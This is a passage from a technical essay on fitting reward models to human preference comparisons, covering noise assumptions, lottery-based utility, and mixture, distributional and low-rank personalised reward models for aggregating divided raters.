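The choice of curve usually matters less. When A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic curve puts B at 2.20 / (1.39 + 2.20) = 0.61 of the way from C to A. The normal curve gives differences of 0.84 and 1.28, which put B at 1.28 / 2.12 = 0.60. The logistic curve predicts that A beats C 97.3% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 98.3%. It would take about a thousand answers to that one question to tell the curves apart.

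Careless answers do more damage. Suppose Maria clicks at random in one answer out of ten. Her underlying preferences must then be stronger than the 80% and 90% suggest, and B's place rises to 0.64. If she picked B over C 95% of the time, the ordinary logistic fit would put B at 0.68. But with that many random clicks, a completely firm preference would also produce 95%, so her answers would put no upper limit on the gap between B and C.

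With enough different outputs, the analyst doesn't need to assume a particular curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities. If Maria picks A over M as often as she picks M over C, then M's utility is halfway between A's and C's under any rising curve. The analyst can find the halfway point between A and M in the same way, and keep dividing the intervals. Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) proves that, under certain conditions, choice probabilities determine a utility up to its zero and unit, with equal probabilities corresponding to equal differences. The method still requires Maria's noise to be the same for every pair.

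That assumption is doubtful. Suppose A and B are long technical answers that she finds hard to judge, so her noise scale for this pair is twice what it is for B and C. The true difference between A and B is then 2.77 rather than 1.39, and B's place falls from 0.61 to 0.44. In the two-party example, where party 2's utilities mirror party 1's, this change moves the Nash solution from B to a coin flip between A and C. Giving every pair its own noise scale doesn't solve the problem, because any positive difference in utility could then explain any probability above one half, and the comparisons would reveal only a ranking.

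Noise probably also varies between prompts. Maria may judge recipes reliably but tax advice almost at random, because she can't tell good tax advice from bad. The fitted reward differences between tax answers will then be small, even if the quality of tax advice matters more to her than anything about recipes. Training on the average reward would mostly improve the recipes. The mistake can't be detected from her comparisons, because she never compares a recipe with tax advice.

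### From choice frequencies to lotteries

Even if the other three premises hold exactly, comparisons of certain outputs don't show how Maria chooses between lotteries. The Bradley–Terry formula can be written in another way. If each output has a strength S(x) = e^(R(x)), then

P(x over y) = S(x) / (S(x) + S(y)).

Maria's strengths for A, B and C are 36, 9 and 1. They give the same probabilities as her rewards, 36/45 or 80% for choosing A over B and 9/10 or 90% for choosing B over C. On the reward scale B is 0.61 of the way from C to A, but on the strength scale it is 8/35, or 0.23, of the way. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility "relatively cardinal" when it is fixed, up to the choice of zero and unit, only within one form of representation. The logistic model fixes Maria's rewards only once the analyst has decided to represent her choices by differences, and ratios of strengths represent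 those choices equally well.

Her choices between lotteries can distinguish the two scales. If her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility follows the rewards, b is 0.61 and she prefers B to a fair coin flip between A and C. If it follows the strengths, b is 0.23 and she prefers the coin flip. It may also follow neither scale, since any increasing function of her rewards could be her utility for lotteries without changing her comparisons.

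Economists in the first half of the twentieth century mostly held that choices reveal a ranking and nothing more. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that acts of choice can't express the intensity of preferences. Two later approaches seemed to prove him wrong. One uses choice frequencies, as in Debreu's theorem. If Maria picks w over x more often than y over z, then

v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z)

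for a utility v. The other approach uses lotteries. If she prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, then ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x) for her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u, which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Debreu's theorem in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects* (1958) needs only even-chance lotteries to determine the utility.

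Although u and v each rank differences, this doesn't show that they measure how much more Maria likes one thing than another, or that they are the same scale. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Suppes made unguarded claims that choices between lotteries reveal strength of preference, and seems to have thought that choices in general could give good information about it. They disagree because the axioms behind u concern only attitudes to risk, as Luce and Raiffa had pointed out in 1957, and the axioms behind v concern only how often a person chooses something. Neither set involves strength of preference, so interpreting u as a measure of it requires further axioms. They consider the case for v weaker still, since theorists designed models of random choice for people who have no stable ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one. They argue that it would be strange to credit such people with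 a precise ordering of differences in preference.

Bargaining, however, needs u rather than a measure of strength, so the fitted reward would do if u and v coincided. Baccelli and Mongin's argument shows that the axioms don't guarantee this, but the two scales could still agree for a particular person. Even a perfect measure of how strongly Maria feels might be the wrong input. She could like B exactly halfway between C and A and still prefer B to the coin flip between them, because she dislikes risk.

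The simplest argument that the scales coincide is that Maria may make every choice the same way, by working out the expected utility of each option, adding the same noise and picking the option with the higher total. The rewards fitted to her choices between certain outputs would then also predict her choices between lotteries. But suppose she chooses between a 10% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases. The difference in expected reward is a tenth of 1.39, so this model predicts that she picks the lottery with A only 53% of the time. It seems more likely that she would ignore the 90% chance of C that the lotteries share, compare A with B and pick the lottery with A about 80% of the time. If so, her noise is not the same for lotteries as for certain outputs.

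Training by expected reward assumes the lottery premise even when there is only one rater and no bargain. The premise makes no difference if the policy can give Maria her favourite output for every prompt, because her favourite is the same on every scale. It matters when the policy has to trade off some outputs against others. Suppose one policy always produces B, and another produces A or C with equal probability. B scores higher on the reward scale, with 2.20 against the mixture's average of 1.79, but the mixture scores higher on the strength scale, with an average of 18.5 against 9. Zhong and colleagues rely on the same premise when they multiply the parties' expected rewards.

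### A question about lotteries

The direct test is to ask Maria about lotteries. Suppose A, B and C are drafts of a letter she has to send. The analyst offers her a choice between B for certain and a draw that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, and she must send the draft she gets. This is the usual way to measure von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, except that Maria wavers, so the analyst looks for the q at which she picks each option half the time. As long as the noise in her choices favours neither option, its size doesn't affect this balance point. The balance point should be 0.61 if the lottery premise holds, and 0.23 if the strengths are her utility.

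At q = 0.5, the simple model with the same noise everywhere predicts that she picks B 60% of the time. With 100 answers, 60% is about two standard errors above one half. Nobody can answer the same question 100 times with a fresh mind, so the analyst would have to spread the questions over many sets of drafts whose middle draft has the same fitted position.

The philosopher Donald Davidson and Suppes worried that people's liking or dislike of gambling itself would affect their choices between a guaranteed option and a gamble, so they left guaranteed options out of their theory. An analyst can also avoid them by using four outputs to test the lottery premise with a choice between two gambles. If Maria picks A over B 80% of the time and C over D 90% of the time, the fitted utility difference between C and D is larger than the one between A and B. The lottery premise then predicts that she prefers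 an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or D.

Even the coin used in a gamble can affect a person's choices. When Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran experiments on expected utility in the 1950s, their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones. The experimenters eventually used a die marked with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ, so that neither result was more attractive. The findings were still inconclusive, partly because the model's allowance for errors in the subjects' answers also let them violate the theory being tested.

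One balance point could match the prediction by luck, so the analyst should repeat the test with several outputs between A and C. If all the balance points match the fitted places, the premise holds for Maria over that range. If they instead follow another smooth curve, as they would if her utility followed the strengths, the analyst could use that curve to convert her rewards into utilities before any bargaining. If the points are scattered, no conversion will work. Her choices between lotteries might also fit no expected utility at all, as in the experiments of Maurice Allais and of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Maria would then have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the reward to match.

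A chatbot isn't much like a single gamble, though. If it produces A half the time and C half the time over hundreds of prompts, Maria gets a steady mixture of good and bad answers, so what matters is how she would trade a better answer on one occasion for a worse one on another. In 1955 Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed a question of this kind, asking whether a housewife who has a toaster and a waxer would rather swap the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which improvement she values more, without a lottery or a measure of how often she wavers. Baccelli and Mongin consider choices under uncertainty, random choices and exchanges of this kind, and conclude that only the exchanges are real choices that also reveal differences in preference. In 1965 Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had measured utility differences this way.

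The analyst could ask Maria whether she would rather have a better recipe or better tax advice, starting from a mediocre version of each. The analyst can infer differences in utility from her answers only if the value of a better recipe doesn't depend on the quality of the tax advice, which seems reasonable for unrelated tasks. Since Maria can't judge tax advice herself, the analyst could tell her which version an accountant had checked. If she regularly chose the better tax advice over the better recipe, even though her fitted rewards for tax answers barely differ, the analyst would know that the reward model understates how much tax advice matters to her.

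## Mixture and distributional models of a divided population

A developer can study Maria's preferences only if the dataset records which answers are hers. Many datasets don't, which makes some very different populations look the same. In a divided population, half the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. In an indifferent population, nobody cares which output they get and everyone picks at random. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so a developer can't tell them apart from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

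Now suppose each rater answers two questions, A against B and B against C, and the developer keeps the two answers together. The developer doesn't need to know who the rater is, only that the same person gave both answers.

| One rater's two answers | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | ½ | ¼ |
| A over B, C over B | 0 | ¼ |
| B over A, B over C | 0 | ¼ |
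| B over A, C over B | ½ | ¼ |

Real raters are inconsistent, which makes the pattern harder to detect. If every rater in the divided population follows their own ranking 80% of the time, 68% of raters give two answers that fit a single ranking, against 50% in the indifferent population. About 30 raters are enough to make that gap two standard errors. With Bradley–Terry rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 from best to worst, raters follow their ranking only 62% of the time. The share whose answers fit a single ranking then falls to 53%, and the developer needs about 1,100 raters to make the gap two standard errors.

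Linked answers can also make a population look divided when it isn't. If everyone switched between the two rankings from day to day and gave both answers on the same day, the table would look the same as for a divided population. Asking the two questions a week apart would distinguish the two cases.

### A spread of utilities for each output

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, works with anonymous comparisons. It gives each output a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version, a network returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation τ(x) for output x. The model treats the utilities of two compared outputs as independent draws from normal distributions, so

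P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(τ(x)² + τ(y)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's answer. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that x wins 76% of the time. If x's standard deviation is 3, the prediction drops to 62%. An output that divides people therefore leaves a trace even in anonymous data, because its win rates stay close to 50% against weak and strong rivals alike.

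A normal distribution has only one peak, so it poorly describes an output that some people love and others hate. The categorical version can have two peaks. The developer fixes a set of evenly spaced utility values, and the network returns a probability for each. To predict a comparison between x and y, the model adds up the probabilities of all pairs of values in which x's value is higher, plus half the probability of ties.

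Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden disagreement by comparing two variances, the variance of the mean utilities across outputs and the average variance within an output's own distribution:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an output).

If all raters agreed about everything, r² would be 1. The measure was tested in 2023 on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the dataset's comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one.

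| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless half | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both halves | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly give a lower r² for the mixed data. But 0.53 is the mixed score in one version and the score for a single instruction in the other, so a developer can only compare datasets scored with the same version and can't conclude much from a single value. The hidden difference in this test was also an instruction, so the result shows that r² detects a change in what raters were told to judge. That may be a much sharper division than the ones between people who follow the same instruction. Because r² is computed from anonymous data, it also can't distinguish the two populations in the first table. All three outputs have the same mean in both populations, so r² is zero for each.

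The spreads can be used to penalise responses that raters disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. They tested this on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of these prompts. The categorical model did so for 32% when using the mean and 13% when using the 1st percentile, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%.

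None of this gives the utility of any one person, because the model draws the utilities of x and y independently. It estimates how many people like A and how many like C, but not whether they are the same people. Suppose B is worth 0.4 to everybody, A and C are each worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half, and no deal is worth 0. If the people who like A dislike C, the Nash solution between the two halves is a coin flip between A and C. If the people who like A also like C, the Nash solution gives B with probability 5/6 and A or C otherwise. In both cases, each output has the same distribution of utilities, and comparisons between any two outputs split evenly. The 1st percentile has a similar weakness as a protection for minorities, since the people near the bottom of one output's distribution may be near the top of another's.

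### Fitting a reward to each group

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of K groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward R_k and its own share π_k of the raters. If a rater's comparisons have winners w_i and losers l_i, the probability of all their answers is

Σ_k π_k · Π_i σ(R_k(w_i) − R_k(l_i)).

The product runs over one rater's comparisons, so the developer has to know which answers belong together. Nobody knows which rater belongs to which group, so developers usually fit the model with a procedure called expectation–maximisation:

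1. Start with K different reward functions and a guess at each group's share.
2. For each rater and each group, multiply the group's share by the probability of all the rater's answers under the group's reward. Rescale the K results to add up to 1. They are the rater's probabilities of belonging to each group.
3. Refit each group's reward to all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its rater belongs to the group. Set each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities.
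4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose group 1's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, group 2's are 0, 1 and 2, and the shares are equal. A rater who picks A over B and B over C has an 88% probability of belonging to group 1, which rises to 98% if they also pick A over C. A rater who picks A over B and C over B is equally likely to belong to either group. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better only than nearby ones, so running it from several starting points is useful.

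A simpler variant assigns each rater entirely to their most probable group. This tends to exaggerate differences between groups and can create differences where none exist. For example, if every rater chooses between A and B three times by tossing a coin, the variant puts those who picked A at least twice in one group and the rest in the other. The first group has then picked A 75% of the time and the second 25%, although nobody has a preference. With 31 answers from each rater, the figures are still 57% and 43%. New answers from the same raters would reveal the mistake, because both groups would split evenly.

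*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this simpler variant to language models. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following prompts that described each one's preferences. Each of three datasets had two groups of 40 simulated users, with 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the procedure had put every user in the right group. The team then trained a language model, Tulu2-7B, by the egalitarian rule. At each step they found the group with the lower expected reward and updated the policy to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

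They compared the result with policies trained on a pooled reward, using datasets in which group A had between one and ten times as many users as group B. GPT-4 also judged how often each policy's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts.

| Win rate against the original model | MaxMin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
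| Dataset 1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Dataset 2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Dataset 2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Dataset 3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Dataset 3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The pooled policy clearly fails group B when that group is outnumbered ten to one. In the first dataset, the pooled reward model predicted group B's answers with 42% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The evidence for the mixture is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users as evenly divided when they ran the clustering, so the fair comparison seems to be with the pooled policy for equal groups. Against that policy, group B gains about 8, 2 and 3 percentage points, but a win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The clustering test was also easy, because the simulated users came in two equally large groups and the team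 knew to look for two.

A deeper problem with the egalitarian step is that it finds the worse-off group by comparing the two groups' expected rewards, although the zero of each reward is arbitrary. Adding a large enough constant to group 2's rewards would make group 1 the worse-off group at every step. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable, and training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

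### Clusters and anonymous crowds since 2025

Newer work tends to describe each rater by a vector, so it can group the vectors instead of comparing whole reward models. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep each user's comparisons on their device and send only summaries to a server. The server sorts the users' average vectors into a preset number of clusters. Further training pulls each user's vector towards a prototype for their cluster and keeps the prototypes at right angles to one another.

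On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, they report that the method separates the two kinds of preference and beats models with a single reward. But the division between instructions is easier to find than most divisions between people. The server also uses balanced clustering, which keeps the clusters about equal in size. If 10% of users differed from everybody else and the server made two clusters, the minority's cluster would also have to include majority users amounting to about 40% of all users.

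The method in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does not use rater identities. Raters compare recordings of simulated tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm. An encoder turns each recording into a vector, and the method subtracts the rejected recording's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds a small set of shared directions along which these differences vary most. A new user answers some questions, and the directions that best predict those answers get the largest weights in that user's reward. Kalra and colleagues report that this method predicts new users' preferences better than the variational method of Poddar and colleagues and takes less compute to train.

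The method gets its personal information mostly from the new user, whose answers are known to come from the same person, rather than from the anonymous crowd. If a rater in the crowd had given the opposite answer, the difference vector would point the other way but still vary along the same line. The crowd's choices therefore affect the directions found by principal component analysis only through the average difference, which is normally subtracted first. That average is zero in both the divided and the indifferent populations, so both produce the same directions.

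Those answers don't give a precise estimate either. The weight of each direction depends on the average log-probability of the user's answers, whereas the usual likelihood adds the log-probabilities up. A direction that fits twice as well per answer as another gets twice its weight, whether the user has given 10 answers or 1,000. A rough blend of directions may be good enough for Kalra and colleagues, who want a reward that steers a policy towards the user, but it doesn't measure how the user trades one outcome against another.

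### When the data determine the groups

A clustering algorithm always returns groups, but a different set of groups may fit the data just as well. A model is identifiable if different parameters always lead to different data, apart from swapping the labels of the groups. Suppose raters compare output X with several other outputs that they find as good as one another. Half of the raters pick X 80% of the time and half pick it 40% of the time, so X wins 60% of its comparisons. It would also win 60% if the figures were 70% and 50%. Adding more outputs of the same kind doesn't help tell these two cases apart, because they all tie with one another.

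*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves more generally that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is not identifiable from anonymous pairs, however many options there are. Under the paper's strict definition, one ambiguous set of parameters is enough to break identifiability, but many other mixtures may still be recoverable.

Linking each rater's answers helps to tell these populations apart, up to a point. If each rater compares X with the others twice, 40% of raters pick X both times in the 80/40 population, and 37% do in the 70/50 population. But in a third population, where 20% of raters always pick X and 80% pick it half the time, X also gets 60% of single answers and 40% of raters pick it both times. Three answers from each rater separate this population from the 80/40 one, since 30% of its raters pick X exactly twice, against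 34%. With about 650 raters, that gap is two standard errors. In general, identifying K groups takes 2K − 1 linked answers to this question from each rater, because there are K probabilities and K − 1 free shares to estimate. The difference matters for a bargain because one party in the third population is a small minority that always picks X, while the 80/40 population consists of two equal groups whose answers vary.

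Another remedy is to ask anonymous raters for the best of three or four outputs. The usual model extends Bradley–Terry by making the probability of choosing an output proportional to its strength e^R. In the divided population with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, raters who see all three outputs pick B 31% of the time, while indifferent raters pick it 33% of the time. With about 1,300 answers, that gap is two standard errors wide, so one choice from three outputs gives the developer nearly as much information as two linked comparisons. This inference depends on the extended model, though, and B might also lose votes for some other reason, such as its resemblance to A.

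Several theorems say which kinds of question are enough, assuming that this model holds within each group:

- As Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, reports, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins proved that choices from pairs and triples determine two groups of equal size, for any three or more options.
- For two groups of unequal size, Tang shows that the full set of choice probabilities determines the groups except in a negligible set of cases. This holds even if the sizes are unknown, but Tang has no efficient way to estimate the sizes from data.
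- With at least four options, Zhao and Xia show that two groups are always identifiable from choices among sets of two, three and four, or from each rater's top three in order.

For more than two groups, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that K groups are not identifiable from complete rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer options. With six or more options, the ambiguous cases are negligible as long as there are not too many groups (up to 24 for ten options). As a warning, they cite an Irish election in which earlier researchers had found four voting blocs among rankings of five candidates. A guarantee for four groups would need at least eight candidates, and even the weaker result needs at least six, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

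### Members, groups and the number of groups

Even with the right groups, each group's reward is pooled over its members, so within the group it follows the Borda count. The model treats any difference between members as noise. Suppose all members of a group rank A over B over C, with rewards of 4 for A and 0 for C, but half give B a reward of 0.8 and the other half give it 3.2. Over the whole group, A beats B and B beats C equally often, about 83% of the time, so B's group reward is exactly halfway between those of C and A.

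The group's reward for B is midway between its rewards for A and C, but no member's is. If rewards measure utility for lotteries, half the members would prefer a coin flip between A and C to B, and the other half would much prefer B. A bargainer acting on the group's reward would treat the group as indifferent between B and the coin flip. Dividing the group in two would fix this, but all the members rank the options the same way, so the developer would have to tell them apart by how often their choices between the same options vary.

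The number of groups also determines who is represented in the bargaining. Suppose 60% of users want a chatbot to be formal, 25% want it to be friendly and 15% want it to be blunt. Each user values their own tone at 1, and both the other tones and no deal at 0. A model with two groups might put the users who want friendly replies together with those who want blunt ones. Friendly replies win most comparisons inside that group, so the Nash solution makes half the replies formal, half friendly and none blunt. With three groups, each tone gets a third of the replies. With four groups, the users who want formal replies might be split over a minor point such as the length of replies. They would then count as two parties, and half the replies would be formal again.

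Weighting each party by its size stops a camp from gaining by splitting. The Nash product becomes Π_k (gain of group k)^π_k, where π_k is group k's share of the population. Formal replies then make up 60% of replies whether there are two, three or four groups. But with two groups the blunt camp still gets nothing, because its 15% of the weight goes to friendly replies.

Developers can choose the number of groups by testing how well each model predicts answers held out of training. This helps guard against inventing groups, but a group that makes up 2% of the raters gives only about 2% of the answers, so giving it a separate reward barely changes the average score. The test therefore favours leaving out small minorities, who may have the most to lose from being merged with another group. Developers could add groups until every rater has their own, but each reward would then rest on one person's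 few comparisons.

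## One reward function per person, built on shared features

To fit a separate reward function for each rater, developers often start from a pretrained reward model and keep its embedding, the list of numbers it computes for an output before the final score. In the 2024 model Skywork-Reward, this list has 4,096 entries, so a linear reward function needs 4,096 weights per person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, and had about four comparisons per person for fitting. Countless sets of weights fit all four comparisons but give different results on almost all others.

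Recommender systems have the same shortage of data, and many deal with it by assuming that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. The same assumption for rewards is

R_i(x) = θ_i · f(x) = θ_i1·f_1(x) + … + θ_ir·f_r(x).

Everyone shares the r features f_1 to f_r, each of which assigns a number to an output. Only the r weights in θ_i are specific to person i. With 1,000 raters and 8 features, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 embedding entries, the model has 32,768 shared weights and 8,000 personal ones. A separate model for each rater would require about 4.1 million weights in total.

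### Fitting features and weights together

Nobody chooses the features in advance. The developer learns them along with the weights, by maximising

Σ_i Σ_j log σ(θ_i · (f(w_ij) − f(l_ij))),

where w_ij is the output that person i chose in their j-th comparison and l_ij the one they rejected. Each comparison changes that rater's weights and the shared features, but nobody else's weights. As with a mixture model, the developer needs each rater's answers linked.

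With only one shared feature (r = 1), everyone's reward is a multiple of the same function, so two people can only agree or be exact opposites. If r is as large as the number of raters, the fit can give each rater their own feature, which amounts to a separate reward model for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, warn about this second case and recommend limiting the size of the model or penalising complexity.

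To add a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights:

1. For each of the person's comparisons, compute the r differences f(w) − f(l).
2. Find the θ that maximises the sum of log σ(θ · difference) over those comparisons.

Step 2 is a logistic regression with r unknowns. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local optimum, as expectation–maximisation can. The number of answers it needs depends mainly on r, not on the size of the network that computes the features.

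### Two people and two features

Suppose the features are detail and humour, and there are four answers to one prompt: a plain one (0, 0), a detailed one (1, 0), a funny one (0, 1) and a full one that is both (1, 1). Ines picks the full answer over the plain one 95% of the time, and the detailed one over the funny one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model these are reward differences of about 3 and 1, so

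θ_1 + θ_2 = 3 and θ_1 − θ_2 = 1,

which gives her the weights (2, 1). Karl picks the full answer over the plain one 73% of the time and the detailed one over the funny one only 5% of the time. His sum is 1 and his difference is −3, so his weights are (−1, 2). The model can now predict a choice that neither has made. Ines should pick the funny answer over the plain one 73% of the time, and Karl 88% of the time.

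The feature differences in the two questions must not be multiples of each other. Detailed against plain and full against funny both have the difference (1, 0), so the answers reveal nothing about humour, no matter how often the person answers them.

Now suppose someone doubles every detail score, so that the detailed answer scores 2. Halving everyone's weight on detail leaves all the rewards unchanged. Or suppose the fit had produced the features 2·detail + humour and 2·humour − detail, which rotate the two axes by about 27 degrees and stretch them.

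| | Detail and humour | Detail rescaled | Axes turned | Ines's reward | Karl's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Funny answer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Full answer | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Ines's weights | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | | |
| Karl's weights | (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | (0, 1) | | |

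With the first set of features, Ines seems to care more about detail than humour, and with the second she seems to care equally about both. With the third, she and Karl seem to care about entirely different things, although with the first they both like jokes. The three descriptions make identical predictions, so no comparison could distinguish them.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give the general rule that any invertible r × r matrix can transform the features, and its inverse the weights, without changing the likelihood. The comparisons determine each person's reward differences and the full set of rewards that the features can build, but not any individual feature or weight. A claim that Karl weighs humour twice as heavily as Ines is therefore meaningless unless something outside the fit fixes the humour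 feature. Sorting raters by the distance between their weight vectors is just as arbitrary, because rescaling a feature can change who is closest to whom. A bargain that uses only the rewards isn't affected. For Ines, the reward for the detailed answer is two thirds of the way from the plain answer's to the full answer's in all three descriptions.

The shared form also gives the analyst a new source of cardinal information. With an unrestricted reward, a rater who always makes the same choice between the same answers reveals only a ranking. Suppose Ines is such a rater, and the analyst has her compare the detailed answer with increasingly funny ones. If she switches when the humour score passes 2, a unit of detail is worth two units of humour to her, and the analyst can derive the two thirds without any noise in her choices.

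This depends on rewards being linear in the features the fit happened to learn. If Ines and Karl were the only raters, the analyst could cube both turned features. Each person's ranking would stay the same, but the detailed answer would be 8/27, or 0.30, of the way from plain to full for Ines. With many more raters than features, there is less room for changes like this, because one set of features has to fit all their rankings. As before, none of this shows how Ines would choose between lotteries.

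### Features that a network learns for itself

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their reward-feature model on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from 2024. They replaced its last layer with r outputs, one per feature, and trained the whole network together with each rater's feature weights, which could be positive or negative. The pooled baseline was the same network with a single output.

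Barreto and colleagues simulated the raters using 13 properties that a program can measure exactly, such as a response's length, its share of adverbs, or the share of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property and always picked the response with the higher total score across the properties. In the standard setting, a person liked each property with probability 0.7, and the model trained on answers from 60 people and was tested on how well it adapted to 500 others. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. The model never received the 13 properties and had to learn its own features, 32 in the main version.

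| Answers from the new person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled baseline predicted 62.6% without any answers from the new person. With five or fewer answers from that person, a developer would have done better to use the pooled model. Results also improved with more training raters, as the team's error bound implies, because with too few raters some error remains no matter how many answers each one gives.

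Barreto and colleagues also adapted the pooled model by refitting its last layer to ten of each newcomer's answers. Its accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as before. They conclude that features learned without knowing who answered can't capture how people differ. That may be right, but the lack of improvement may also be due to the number of weights fitted, which is 1,024 in the pooled model's last layer and 32 in the reward-feature model. Two versions with a small neural network on frozen Gemma features did worse than the pooled baseline even with 100 answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when the prompt contained ten of a person's earlier choices.

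The team then checked whether better predictions led to better outputs. Larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each test prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each of the 500 newcomers. The personal model's pick tended to have a higher true score for the newcomer than the pooled model's pick, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew.

These conditions favor the method because the simulated people never make mistakes and their preferences really are weighted sums of a few shared properties. Training in the standard setting used about 192,000 answers, or 3,200 per rater, far more than most real raters give. In a test closer to real people, public reward models trained on human preferences stood in for the users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. The model learned from all but one of these stand-ins and adapted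 to the last with 50 answers. It matched or beat the baselines in most cases, but only after the team had removed every pair on which two or fewer of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

### LoRe and its weights that add up to one

Bose and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, independently developed nearly the same model. They call it LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, because a table of everyone's rewards for every output would have rank r. In their experiments, they freeze the embedding from Skywork-Reward and learn only a linear map from its 4,096 entries to r basis rewards. They divide each rater's part of the log-likelihood by the number of comparisons the rater gave, so that raters who gave more comparisons don't have more influence on the basis.

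LoRe differs mainly in its weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each person, so every personal reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. With one basis reward, everybody gets the same reward. Barreto and colleagues note that constraining the weights this way slightly restricts what the model can express. It can't represent someone whose reward lies outside the range of those averages, even if that reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

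The utilitarian rule needs a common unit, and making each person's weights add up to 1 doesn't provide one, because each basis reward has its own scale. The constraint doesn't make the weights unique either. If the basis is Ines's and Karl's own rewards, their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the basis is instead twice Ines's reward minus Karl's, and twice Karl's minus Ines's, their weights are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), though both people's rewards are unchanged.

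Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, the simulated users are random mixtures of ten reward models, and each comparison sets a user's favourite of eight responses against their least favourite, which makes the choices easy to predict. In the second dataset, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The third is PRISM. In each dataset, half of the users helped to train the basis and the other half were newcomers.

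| | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in training, and newcomers | 1,000 and 1,000 | 20 and 20 | 643 and 643 |
| Answers per training user | 45 | 150 | about 4 |
| Answers per newcomer | 9 | 50 | about 4 |
| Skywork-Reward as released | 76.1% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Pooled model | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

The accuracies are for newcomers. Two other personalized methods, including Poddar and colleagues' variational method, did worse than the pooled model on PRISM's newcomers.

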